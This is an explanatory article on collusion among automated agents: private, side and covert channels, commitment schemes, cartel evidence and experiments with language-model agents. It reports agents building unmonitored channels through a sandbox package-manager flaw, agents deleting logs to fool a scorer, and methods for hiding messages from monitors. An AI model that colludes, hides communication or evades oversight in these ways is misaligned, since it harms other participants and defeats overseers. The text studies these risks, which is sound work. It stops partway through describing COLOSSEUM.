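# Private channels, hidden side agreements and publicly verifiable commitments among automated agents

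## Commitments, channels and collusion: the basic concepts

Automated agents are programs that choose actions, either for themselves or for an owner. They range from a short script that bids in online auctions to a language model that negotiates by e-mail, writes code and spends its owner's money. Two or more agents that interact form a multi-agent system. Each may have private information and its own goals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that agents may adapt to one another over time.

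Automated agents can exchange messages that outsiders cannot read and make agreements that outsiders do not know about. Both abilities have ordinary, honest uses, but they also let a few participants in an auction, market or joint project work against the rest, and they can make a public promise ineffective. A publicly verifiable commitment is a promise that anyone can check, including outsiders. Determining how much such checks can establish when agents may also deal in private requires both game theory and cryptography.

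In economics, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A full description lists the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and each player's payoff from every outcome, which is a number measuring how good that outcome is for that player. A strategy is a complete plan of action. An equilibrium (more exactly, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A mechanism, such as an auction or a voting system, is a game whose rules somebody designed for a purpose.

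### A deposit, and a promise that defeats it

An equilibrium can be worse for everyone than some other outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Agents A and B each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. So both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

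Suppose the two can talk beforehand. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Here it changes nothing, because A wants B to cooperate whatever A plans to do, so A's announcement "I will cooperate" carries no information. Cheap talk tends to work better the closer the parties' interests are, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Two delivery robots that only want to avoid a collision need little more. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players already know everything relevant but have no way to commit themselves to cooperating.

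A commitment is a restriction on an agent's own future actions that the agent cannot drop at will, or can drop only at some loss to itself. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which attach a penalty to an action, from "hard" ones, which remove the action altogether, as an army does when it burns its boats so that it cannot retreat. They also point out that the terms of a commitment matter. If A commits to cooperating unconditionally, B defects and gets a payoff of 5. If A commits to cooperating if and only if B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

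A pair of deposits achieves the same result by penalizing defection. Each agent pays 3 into an account that everyone can inspect, and forfeits the money if it defects. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector brings 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is now the better choice in both cases, and any deposit above 2 would be enough.

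Now suppose an outsider, C, secretly promises A a payment of 4 for defecting. C might be a rival that profits if A and B's joint venture fails. A then gets 5 − 3 + 4 = 6 by defecting. B cooperates because it has seen the deposit and relies on it, and gets 0.

| A's payoff | Both cooperate | Only A defects | Only B defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Deposit of 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
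| Deposit of 3 and secret promise of 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The public arrangement was genuine, since A did pay the deposit and forfeit it. But its strength depended on a sum that only A and C knew. If C offers an amount *b*, the deposit keeps A from defecting only if it exceeds 2 + *b*, and since B does not know *b*, B cannot tell whether a deposit of 3, or even 30, is enough. The deposit still had some effect, because C had to offer more than 1 to make A defect, and an outsider with less than that to gain from A's defection would not have made the offer. Had C's promise been public, B could have refused to pay in, defected as well and ended up better off by 1.

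Real penalty schemes have the same weakness. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) contrast commitments secured by cryptographic proof with "optimistic" ones, which rely on monitoring and punishing defectors. Optimistic designs were more common in practice at the time. They fall short where a breach can occasionally bring a very large gain, and the paper mentions a $20 million loss caused by exploiting an imbalance of this kind.

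C faces the same commitment problem that its promise exploits. Once A has defected, C would rather keep the 4, and A can foresee this. C's word alone is therefore cheap talk, and the scheme works only if something makes C pay, such as a reputation to lose, a third party that holds the money, or a contract. A side contract is an enforceable agreement that some participants in a mechanism make about how to act in it, and that the mechanism does not provide for. Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* studies contracts that players sign to coordinate their actions in an existing game. Its examples include cartels and rings of auction bidders, but also governments that settle a dispute peacefully, so a side contract need not be improper. Commitment power in general is also neutral, since a device that makes a promise believable does the same for a threat.

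B therefore had three things to verify. Existence means that the commitment was made, which B could check by looking at the account before the game. Execution means that the commitment was kept or its penalty applied, and B could watch A forfeit the 3. Exclusivity means that no other commitment overrides the visible one, which no single document could show. To rule out other agreements directly, B would have had to know every account, contract and conversation through which A might gain by defecting.

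### Private, side and covert channels

A private channel is any means of communication whose contents outsiders cannot read, whether or not they know the channel exists. For example, the operator of a trading platform may see that two agents exchanged forty encrypted messages in the minute before an auction closed, but be unable to read them.

A side channel is a route of communication other than the one the system's designer provided. (In computer security, the term also covers information that leaks through timing or power use.) *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent incident in which agents built channels to one another that nobody had intended or was monitoring. The agents were in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and they exploited a flaw in a package manager, the software that fetches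 program libraries.

A covert channel hides a message inside permitted messages or actions, so outsiders do not notice that it exists. For example, suppose two bidding agents may submit only prices. If their owners have agreed that a final digit of 7 means "the next lot is yours", the agents can send that message through the public list of bids. Cryptographers also use the term subliminal channel. In the classic thought experiment, which Rose and colleagues trace to a 1984 paper by Simmons, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that the warden reads before passing them on. Encryption would not help because the warden would stop any letter he could not understand, so the prisoners must hide their plan in letters that look innocent.

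### Tools for hiding, binding and proving

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the holder of the right key can read. In its older form, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, which they must have shared in advance. Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret key. Each agent publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and keeps private a second key that decrypts the message. Shared keys are still useful. For example, two agents that hold the same secret can later generate the same random-looking numbers without sending each other anything.

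A digital signature is a tag that the signer computes for a particular text using a secret key. The tag does not hide the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it fits. A valid tag shows that the holder of the secret key approved this exact wording, and changing a single character makes the check fail. If A had signed the deposit agreement this way, B could have shown the signature to any third party as evidence that the agreement existed.

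A commitment scheme is the digital version of a sealed envelope. The agent publishes a short string computed from a value and a random number, and later reveals both so that everyone can repeat the computation. The scheme is hiding if nobody can learn the value before the agent reveals it, and binding if the agent cannot later reveal a different value. The name can be confusing because the scheme fixes the value but does not force the agent to act on it. An agent that has committed to a bid of 80 can still refuse to reveal it. Making refusal costly also requires a commitment in the game-theoretic sense, such as a deposit that the agent forfeits if it does not reveal the bid in time.

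A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If A and B want to keep their contract confidential, they could publish it in sealed form and prove that it contains a penalty of at least 3 for defection, without disclosing the exact penalty or any other clause. Cryptographers have extended the idea to the rules of entire mechanisms. A proof covers only the statement proven, so a proof about this contract gives no information about a second contract that A may have signed with C.

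Smart contracts are strongest at execution. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that holds money and pays it out by fixed public rules. It could hold the two deposits and return or withhold them without relying on an official who might forget or take a bribe. But it can react only to what is recorded on the ledger. If the defection is a late delivery or a leaked file, someone has to report it. Sun and colleagues list among the open weaknesses of such systems the question of whether a commitment's inputs reflect the true state of the world.

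Trusted hardware is an area of a processor that runs known code, hides its data even from the machine's owner, and can attest to what it is running with a signed statement that others can check. If agent A's decision program runs there, A can show B the code that will make the choice, which is close to a hard commitment. B must then trust the manufacturer instead of A, and must also trust that nobody has broken the chip's protections. The attestation also does not cover other machines, where A's owner may be running something else.

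The simplest arrangement is often a mediator, a party through which all messages pass. People may trust a mediator in some respects but not others. An auction house, for example, may be reliable about delivering the goods but less reliable about keeping bids private. Sun and colleagues describe a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who reads the bids first can add a false bid of 99 and collect 99. They also describe mediators that vouch for what program each agent is running. Such a mediator has an incentive to take bribes for false reports, because no single agent can produce evidence of the cheating.

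C can use all these tools just as B can. A signed, encrypted promise of 4, with the money already held by a third party, is a better side contract than a private promise without these safeguards.

### Collusion

Whether A and C colluded depends on the definition of collusion, and there is no agreed one. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that the word ordinarily refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but they apply it to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) includes both secrecy and a departure from the rules that the system's designer intended.

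Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, take a different way and define collusion by its effect on payoffs. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate the definition as follows. Let $U^k(\pi)$ be the total payoff that agent *k* can expect when all agents follow the combination of strategies $\pi$. A second combination $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to $\pi$ if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, no agent is both, and

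$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every colluder } j, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every victim } i.$$

Strong collusion also requires that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both be Nash equilibria. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for weak collusion in their experiments, because language models do not necessarily play equilibria.

In the deposit example, the baseline is cooperation, with 3 for each agent. After C's promise, A has 6 and B has 0. If A's defection is worth more than 4 to C, then A and C are colluders and B is their victim, regardless of what A intended or whether anyone finds out. A definition that doesn't depend on intent is useful for software because, as Hammond and colleagues remark, it is hard to ascribe an intent to collude to a simple trading algorithm. They add that the usual distinction between explicit collusion, which involves communication, and tacit collusion, which doesn't,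 may not hold for agents that communicate in ways very different from ours.

But the inequalities are too broad. Two firms satisfy them by jointly developing a better product and taking customers from a third. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a clearer example, in which an AI monitor catches another AI system hacking a data centre and reports it to a human, who shuts that system down. By the payoff test, the monitor and the human have colluded against the hacker. The post concludes that "collusion" only means cooperation the speaker disapproves of.

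One commenter there says collusion simply means a secret agreement. The post's author cites a counterexample, the OpenAI agents that coordinated over an unsanctioned message board in 2026. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found only rare and weak signs that those agents were trying to evade human detection, but everyone still called it collusion. Another commenter disagrees with this reading because the agents did try to delete logs. The author responds that they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Friends who plan a surprise party also have a secret agreement, but nobody accuses them of collusion. Secrecy seems to be common in collusion, but it is a poor test for it.

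It is better to keep the test of effect and interpret it in light of the system's purpose. Collusion is then coordination by some participants that benefits them at the expense of others or of the system's purpose. Including the purpose covers cases with no individual victim, such as two agents that are supposed to check each other's code but approve everything unread. It also helps with the awkward cases, since markets exist partly so that better products can take customers from worse ones, and a monitor exists to report. Somebody still has to say what the purpose is, and the post has a point there. This is seldom difficult for an auction with published rules, but it may be for a loose society of agents with different owners.

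### Why agents need privacy

Most private communication probably has ordinary reasons, and it is not evidence of collusion. An agent ordering machine parts may have to send trade-secret drawings, and one booking a medical appointment handles a diagnosis. Dafoe and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let others use such data for one narrow purpose, such as medical research across many patients' records, while keeping them otherwise private. An agent's program can also be confidential, and Sun and colleagues expect that agents will often decline to reveal their parameters for privacy or commercial reasons.

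Bargaining positions need protection too. Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to 100 and the seller would accept 60. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the seller's agent can read the buyer's instructions, it will ask for 100 or just under, and the buyer's owner will lose nearly all the benefit of the deal. Something similar happens daily on blockchains where orders are visible before they take effect. Whoever decides the sequence of orders can place its own trade directly before or after someone else's and profit from the price movement. Sun and colleagues discuss this practice under its industry name, maximal extractable value.

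Requiring all agents to communicate in the open would therefore hurt many honest users, and it would stop C's offer only if A and C obeyed the rule. B needs to know only whether anyone has promised A more for defecting than A stands to lose, which does not require seeing A's drawings or price limits.

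## What a private channel adds to coordination

A private channel can help a group of agents pool what they know, settle on one plan among several, randomise together so that an opponent cannot predict their moves, and check whether each of them has kept its word. Secrecy is essential for only some of these benefits and hardly matters for the rest. There is also a serious argument that easy private talk weakens a cartel.

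### Pooling information and settling on a plan

Suppose a seller offers a licence for 40. The licence is worth 100 if two technical tests both come out well and nothing otherwise, and each test independently has an even chance of going well. A buying agent has seen one result and a partner agent has seen the other. Acting alone, the buyer purchases whenever its own result is good. The licence is then worth 50 on average, so the buyer gains 10 on average. Its own result is good half the time, so its expected gain is 5. If the partner shares its result, the buyer purchases only when both are good and gains 60 with probability 1/4, an expected gain of 15. A seller who could read the partner's message would raise the price to 100 in those cases, and the gain would disappear. The partner must also be honest, which is easy to arrange if the two agents split the profit and hard if they are rivals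 for the same licence.

Settling on a plan is a different problem, because the agents may already know everything relevant and still not know what the others will do. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, built this problem into an experiment on price-fixing. Pairs of students chose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods, with these payoffs:

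| Own price | Period 1: other Low | Other Medium | Other High | Period 2: other Low | Other Medium | Other High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

In period 2, any matching pair of prices is an equilibrium and gives each player 30, 90 or 120. Both do best when both choose High, but a player who chooses High while the other chooses Medium gets only 4. After ten rounds without communication, 53 percent of period 2 choices were Medium. The message "let's both choose High" would solve this, since a player who believes it wants to act on it. The players could send it publicly, unless a customer or regulator who would react to it was listening.

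Period 1 is harder. If both choose High, they get 60 each, but a player who switches to Medium gets 114. High prices are stable only if the players also agree to choose High in period 2 if both kept the deal and Low if either broke it. Cheating then earns 114 + 30 = 144 in total, while keeping the deal earns 60 + 120 = 180. Threatening Medium is not enough, because the cheater would still earn 114 + 90 = 204. So the players need to agree on a conditional plan with a harsh enough penalty, not just on a price.

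### A coin that the opponent cannot see

Suppose the two partners now face an opponent. Each partner picks heads or tails, and the opponent guesses a side at the same moment. The partners win if their picks match and the opponent guesses the other side.

If the partners choose independently, picking heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, they win with probability *pq* against a guess of tails and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) against a guess of heads. The product of these is *p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1/16, so the smaller of the two is never more than 1/4. Independent partners can therefore guarantee a win probability of at most 1/4, which they achieve by each tossing a fair coin.

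If the partners both follow a coin that only they can see, they always match and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so they win with probability 1/2. If the opponent also sees the coin, the opponent names the side it shows, and the partners always lose. Shared randomness therefore helps here only if it is secret, but the secrecy need not be perfect. If the opponent sees the coin with probability *s* and otherwise guesses, the partners win with probability (1 − *s*)/2, which beats independent play when *s* is below 1/2.

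Encryption over a public channel gives the same 1/2. One partner tosses a coin, encrypts the result with the other's public key and posts it publicly. The encryption must use fresh randomness each time, because otherwise the opponent could encrypt "heads" and "tails" itself and see which one matches. With a sound scheme, an opponent with realistic computing power can do no better than guess. Knowing that the partners have communicated doesn't help the opponent unless it can also block the message, which would push them back to 1/4. Once the partners share a secret key, they can use it to generate the coin tosses for every later round, so blocking their messages no longer stops them from coordinating.

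Partners who have no channel can sometimes generate shared secret randomness through their play. *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Gossner and Tomala, 2007) studies teams whose members observe things about past play that their opponent does not. Suppose the opponent in the matching game misses every third round. In that round the partners toss separate coins and win with probability 1/4, but afterwards both know two random moves that the opponent never saw. They use these moves as shared coins in the next two rounds, one per round, and win each with probability 1/2, for an average of 5/12 over the three rounds. The team accepts a lower chance of winning now to gain secret randomness for later, and the paper characterises the best balance between the two.

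Bavly and Neyman, in *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality* (2014), also drop the hidden observations, so everyone sees every move. Concealment depends instead on players' limited memory or limited program size. A player with enough capacity can use its visible moves to steer weaker partners, in a pattern too complex for an opponent of intermediate capacity to follow. Because such a team coordinates entirely through public moves, removing private channels would not stop it.

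Partners sometimes coordinate better when neither can see the other's instructions. Suppose two firms can each hold back production or expand. If both hold back, each gets 4. If one expands, it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both expand, both get 0. A public coin that decides who expands gives each an average of 3. A mediator can raise that average to 10/3 by choosing with equal probability among three outcomes (both hold back, only the first expands, only the second expands) and privately telling each firm its own part. A firm told to expand knows that the other is holding back, so it does best by obeying. A firm told to hold back thinks the other is equally likely to do either, so it expects 2.5 whatever it does and has no reason to disobey. The instructions have to stay private because a firm that knew both had been told to hold back would expand.

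Game theorists call such a plan a correlated equilibrium. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000) how two players can carry one out with no mediator. Both know the list of possible instruction pairs, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The first player shuffles the list, encrypts both halves of every pair and sends the result.
2. The second player picks one pair at random. It scrambles the encryption of the first player's half, so that the first player cannot recognise which pair it was, and adds a secret number to its own half, which the encryption scheme allows without decrypting. It sends both back.
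3. The first player decrypts them. It learns its own instruction and sees the other's only in masked form, and it returns the masked value.
4. The second player subtracts its secret number and learns its own instruction.

Each player uses zero-knowledge proofs during the procedure to show that it followed the steps. The result holds only if both players have limited computing power and each expects that, if it quits midway, the other will respond with the play that hurts the quitter most. The procedure would appeal to a cartel because it replaces a human mediator, who would know the whole plan and could testify about it.

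### Checking conduct that nobody can see

Firms that meet in the same market year after year can punish a firm that cheats, but only if they find out, and often they can't. Industrial buyers, for example, tend to negotiate prices individually, so a firm sees neither its rivals' prices nor their sales. When its own sales fall, it may not know whether a rival undercut it or customers just bought less.

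Awaya and Krishna showed in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) that cheap talk can help firms collude when they cannot see each other's prices. In their model, firms set prices secretly in every period and sales are random. The firms' sales are closely correlated while they charge the same price, and a secret price cut weakens the correlation. After each period the firms announce their sales, and nobody can verify the announcements. Awaya and Krishna hold fixed how much firms care about the future and identify conditions under which firms that talk can earn close to monopoly profits, but no equilibrium without talk comes close. Broadly, the conditions are that sales are noisy but strongly correlated at equal prices.

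A simplified example shows why the messages help. Two firms each earn 10 per period if they collude and 4 if they compete, and a firm that secretly cuts its price earns 15 for one period. Both firms value a payment next period at 90 percent of one now, so permanent collusion is worth 100 to each firm and permanent competition 40. When their prices are equal, each firm's sales are equally likely to be high or low, and the two firms' sales match 95 percent of the time. After one firm cuts its price, the other firm's sales are low with probability 55 percent instead of 50, and the two firms' sales are independent of each other.

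If the firms stay silent, a price cut makes the victim only 5 percentage points more likely to see low sales. Even if low sales turned permanent collusion into permanent competition, the cheat's expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7, less than its gain of 5. If the firms instead announce their sales and compete forever after the first mismatch, honest firms' announcements mismatch 5 percent of the time. A cheat does best by always announcing "low", but its announcements still mismatch 45 percent of the time, 40 percentage points more often. Because accidental mismatches can end collusion, it is now worth about 81, or 41 more than competition. The expected loss from cheating is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 × 41, or nearly 15. Honest firms also want to tell the truth, because their own sales are their best guess at what the other will announce.

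In a later paper, Awaya and Krishna note that talk before a one-off game lets players coordinate and even correlate their moves. The sales announcements instead concern what has already happened and allow each firm to compare its experience with the other's.

Real cartels have exchanged such reports. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the five producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, who colluded from the early 1990s to 1995. Each company reported its monthly sales by phone or mail to a manager at Ajinomoto, one of the five, who compiled a scorecard. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy product from companies that had sold less. The citric acid cartel worked similarly and also hired Swiss auditors. In November 1991 its members determined that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from a competitor.

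Members therefore lost money by reporting high sales, and they sometimes lied. Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Most reports nonetheless seem to have been honest, which is puzzling.

To explain it, Harrington and Skrzypacz model *n* firms with equal costs that set prices secretly. Total demand is random, and prices affect only how the firms share it. Each firm announces its sales and pays the others *z* per announced unit, split equally. Selling one more unit then costs a firm *z*, plus the *z*/(*n* − 1) it would have received had a rival made the sale. The total, *nz*/(*n* − 1), acts like a higher production cost and makes each firm want to charge more without further policing.

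Firms are still tempted to lie about their sales, so the scheme makes the cartel more likely to collapse into permanent competition when the announced total is low. A firm that hides a sale saves *z* but puts its future profits at risk. Firms have no reason to exaggerate either, because doing so raises their own payment and may push the total above what the market could have bought, which also threatens the cartel.

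Let μ be average total demand and *M* its maximum. In the simplest case, where the competitive price is cost plus a constant, the scheme is an equilibrium for sufficiently patient firms if

$$\frac{\mu}{M-\mu} > n-1.$$

If all levels of demand between a minimum and a maximum are equally likely, the maximum must be less than *n*/(*n* − 2) times the minimum. Two firms meet this condition whenever the minimum is above zero. For three firms the limit is 3, for four it is 2, and for five, the number in the lysine cartel, it is about 1.67. Only unexpected swings in demand count, so seasonal changes and the business cycle matter less. Harrington and Skrzypacz consider the condition plausible for the commodities in which cartels tend to form.

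This result is weaker than Awaya and Krishna's because it shows that reports and payments can sustain collusion, but not that collusion would fail without communication. It also involves more than cheap talk, because money changes hands. The payments seem to be important. In an earlier model where everyone could see sales but not prices, *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) found that punishing all firms equally could not sustain any collusion, but making firms above quota compensate those below could.

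Field data give the theory only qualified support. *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* examines 135 cartels that the European Commission has uncovered since 1980. Cartels that combined sales reports with payments did not last significantly longer than others. The paper then uses differences in the firms' languages to correct for the fact that cartels choose whether to adopt the scheme. After this correction, the evidence is consistent with longer duration. The support therefore depends heavily on the correction, and the sample includes only cartels that were detected.

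None of these schemes requires the messages to be unreadable. Lysine buyers who saw the monthly scorecards could have taken them to the authorities, but they could not have used them to beat the cartel the way the opponent beats the partners in the matching example.

### Cheap forgiveness

All these arrangements assume that the members will carry out the punishment, but after a breach they may not want to. A price war hurts the victim as well as the cheat, so both would be better off abandoning it and returning to high prices. If they can meet in secret, nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. A firm that foresees this has no reason to fear a price war, and it cheats and then proposes a fresh start. Its partners foresee that too, so they never trust the original agreement. The private channel that makes a cartel easy to form would then also remove the threat of punishment that sustains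 it.

*Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?* (McCutcheon 1997) argues that the Sherman Act, the American law that forbids competitors to discuss prices, may help firms collude if it makes meetings costly but not very costly. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to each firm over its lifetime, and a price war to punish a breach would cost each firm 40. If the expected fine for a meeting is 10, the firms will meet again after a breach and call off the war. If the fine is 150, they will never meet. If it is 60, they will meet once to form the cartel but not again to forgive a breach, so the threat of war is believable. This would also explain why the legislature chose small penalties.

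By the same reasoning, automated agents with free and undetectable encryption are in the worst position to collude, because they can so easily agree to forgive cheating. Cooper and Kühn's game has this structure. After cheating in period 1, the players can choose Low, as agreed, and get 30 each, or choose High and get 120 each. If they always agree to choose High, a cheater earns 114 + 120 = 234, compared with 180 for honesty, so collusion in period 1 should disappear.

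The argument is weaker when the victim gains from the punishment. A lysine producer that had sold less than its quota received orders from the one that had oversold, so it had good reason to insist on them. Cooper and Kühn also point out that players can sustain more collusion despite renegotiation when no single continuation is best for all of them. Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme is still partly vulnerable, because it deters hidden sales with a permanent collapse of collusion that hurts everyone, and the members would have every reason to meet and cancel it. Agents could also bind themselves never to cancel a punishment, but this requires an enforceable side agreement.

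### What people did in the laboratory

Cooper and Kühn tested the forgiveness argument with 346 students. Each played the two-period game for 20 rounds, with a new, randomly chosen partner in each round. Nobody could communicate for the first ten rounds, and by the tenth round, 86 percent chose Low in period 1. One group of 64 continued without communication and moved further toward Low. The other groups could now exchange cheap talk.

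| Communication from round 11 | Students | High prices in period 1 by the end | Victims of cheating who still chose High in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed prices for period 1 only | 68 | almost none | 9% |
| Proposed prices, with a plan for period 2 | 74 | 12% | 33% |
| Free chat before period 1 | 64 | 72% | 45% |
| Free chat before each period | 76 | highest of all, with no decline | 65% |

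The second and third groups could both make the threat that theory requires. Students with the fixed format threatened often enough, but 90 percent of their explicit threats called for Medium, which leaves cheating profitable. In free chat, every explicit threat called for Low. Students who received one were about 26 percentage points less likely to cheat, while receiving a promise of good behaviour made no significant difference. A restricted message format may not prevent collusion among automated agents, because a program that can read the payoff table could avoid the students' arithmetic mistake.

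Results from the group that could chat between periods confirmed the first half of the forgiveness argument but contradicted the second. After one player cheated, someone proposed returning to High in 89 percent of conversations, and 64 percent of those pairs succeeded. Cheating gained players an average of 35 points in rounds 15 and 16, but collusion still held up better than in any other group.

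Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the chat also let victims vent their anger, as 73 percent of them did. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." For most people, a scolding may be a real penalty that is easy to impose, but the evidence is indirect. Fifty-six of the 76 students were never scolded, and they broke only 2 percent of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49 percent, rising slightly to 52 percent after they had been scolded. Scolding therefore did not visibly reform those who received it, and the explanation depends on the assumption that the honest majority kept their agreements because they feared being scolded.

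Other results fit this reading. When Cooper and Kühn let players using the fixed message format revise their plans between periods, collusion neither rose nor fell. They cite a similar experiment by Andersson and Wengström (2010) in which renegotiation reduced cooperation. The damage that McCutcheon's argument predicts may therefore occur mainly where partners cannot make each other feel bad, as with bidding scripts. Only tests of AI agents can show whether the same is true of language models.

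Communication also raised prices in experiments with other market designs. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, compared markets of various sizes in which firms competed on price, with and without communication. Communication raised profits at every size, and most in medium-sized markets. Normann (2012), presenting the same experiments, reported that firms continued to collude successfully after the experimenters switched communication off. An observer who starts monitoring a channel late may therefore find no messages even though prices are still high.

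Two firms can often collude without a private channel. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran markets of two, four and six firms that chose quantities, and found that pairs colluded more easily than larger groups when firms could not talk. They argue that conditions that favour collusion in general can make an explicit cartel less likely, because it would add little. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compares free written messages with price announcements alone. Free messages produced coordinated high prices in every market structure. Their advantage over announcements was greater in markets with more firms and with firms that differed from one another, where an agreement has the most details to settle.

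The content of the messages also matters. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) separated "hard" information (verifiable facts about past conduct) from "soft" information (unverifiable statements about future plans), and found that soft information raised prices substantially and hard information only slightly. This fits poorly with theories of monitoring, in which reports about past conduct sustain coordination. People may find it harder to agree on a plan than to police one. If so, software that can compute the plan directly might depend more on the reports.

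Most of these experiments compare talk with silence, with no opponent or regulator trying to listen in, so they measure the value of communication but provide little evidence about secrecy. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* is more relevant to secrecy because it varied whether firms faced penalties for forming a cartel. With penalties in place, participants were significantly less likely to discuss price-fixing openly, and average prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. The paper's analysis suggests that penalties work partly by making conspirators vague. Agents whose messages nobody else can read would not have that reason to be vague.

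## Experiments and incidents with AI agents that had private channels

Experiments with people cannot show whether language models would use a private channel as people do. Researchers have since given or offered AI agents such channels in markets, team projects and games. In 2026 they also discovered agents that were already communicating through channels nobody had provided. All these agents are language models that receive a prompt, which is a written description of their situation and goal, and respond with messages and actions.

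### Higher asking prices and fewer sales

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of letting sellers in a simulated market message each other. Buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices, and when a bid was at least as high as an ask, the two agents traded at the price halfway between. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at 100 dollars and five sellers valued it at 80, so the competitive price was 90. Each agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds, and its prompt told it to make as much profit as possible. In ten sessions, each seller could also send the other sellers one message per round, and in ten others it could not. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

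Sellers who could talk asked for more than 90 on average, and their asking prices moved closer together during the session, but they earned less in total. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have moved each average.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 613 (385 to 919) |
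| Messages | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 451 (381 to 521) |
| Messages, with an overseer | 86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | 365 (258 to 481) |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | 378 (200 to 593) |
| Messages, with both | 96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | 450 (326 to 579) |

Dividing the profits by the average margin above 80 suggests that the talking sellers sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots, and the silent ones about 79. These estimates are rough because the average price isn't weighted by the number of lots sold in each round. The talking sellers held out for prices that the buyers often refused. Neither group did well, since five sellers who each sold a lot at 90 in every round would have earned 1,500 together.

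Talking may therefore have hurt both sides of the market. By the payoff test for collusion, which requires the colluders to gain, these sellers did not collude successfully. However, the profit intervals overlap so widely that the true difference could be zero or favour the talkers. The talking sellers also turned more of their high asks into profit towards the end, so they might have done better in longer sessions.

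Agrawal and colleagues then had an overseer model read every message in the channel, and the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. The average price fell to 86.24. A message from the "CEO" that threatened to decommission sellers with thin margins raised it to 96.26, and adding the overseer to this threat made almost no difference. The same message said that management tracked the average price of each seller's trades. Each seller therefore had a reason to ask for a higher price even without colluding, so the high average is weak evidence of collusion.

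### A secret channel inside a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that share one goal, unlike rival sellers, who have an obvious motive to fix prices. In one setting, agents divide up software tasks. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours, discusses the options with the others on a public board, and then picks one task or none. The team gains points for finishing tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for duplicated work.

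The researchers then added a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They left the prompts unchanged and described the channel neutrally. To see whether the pair benefited, they calculated each agent's regret, which is the extra reward it could have had by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. The pair's advantage is

$$\text{advantage} = \text{average regret of the other agents} - \text{average regret of the pair}.$$

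If each member of the pair could have gained 1 more point and each of the others could have gained 4 more, the pair's advantage is 3. As a second measure, another language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

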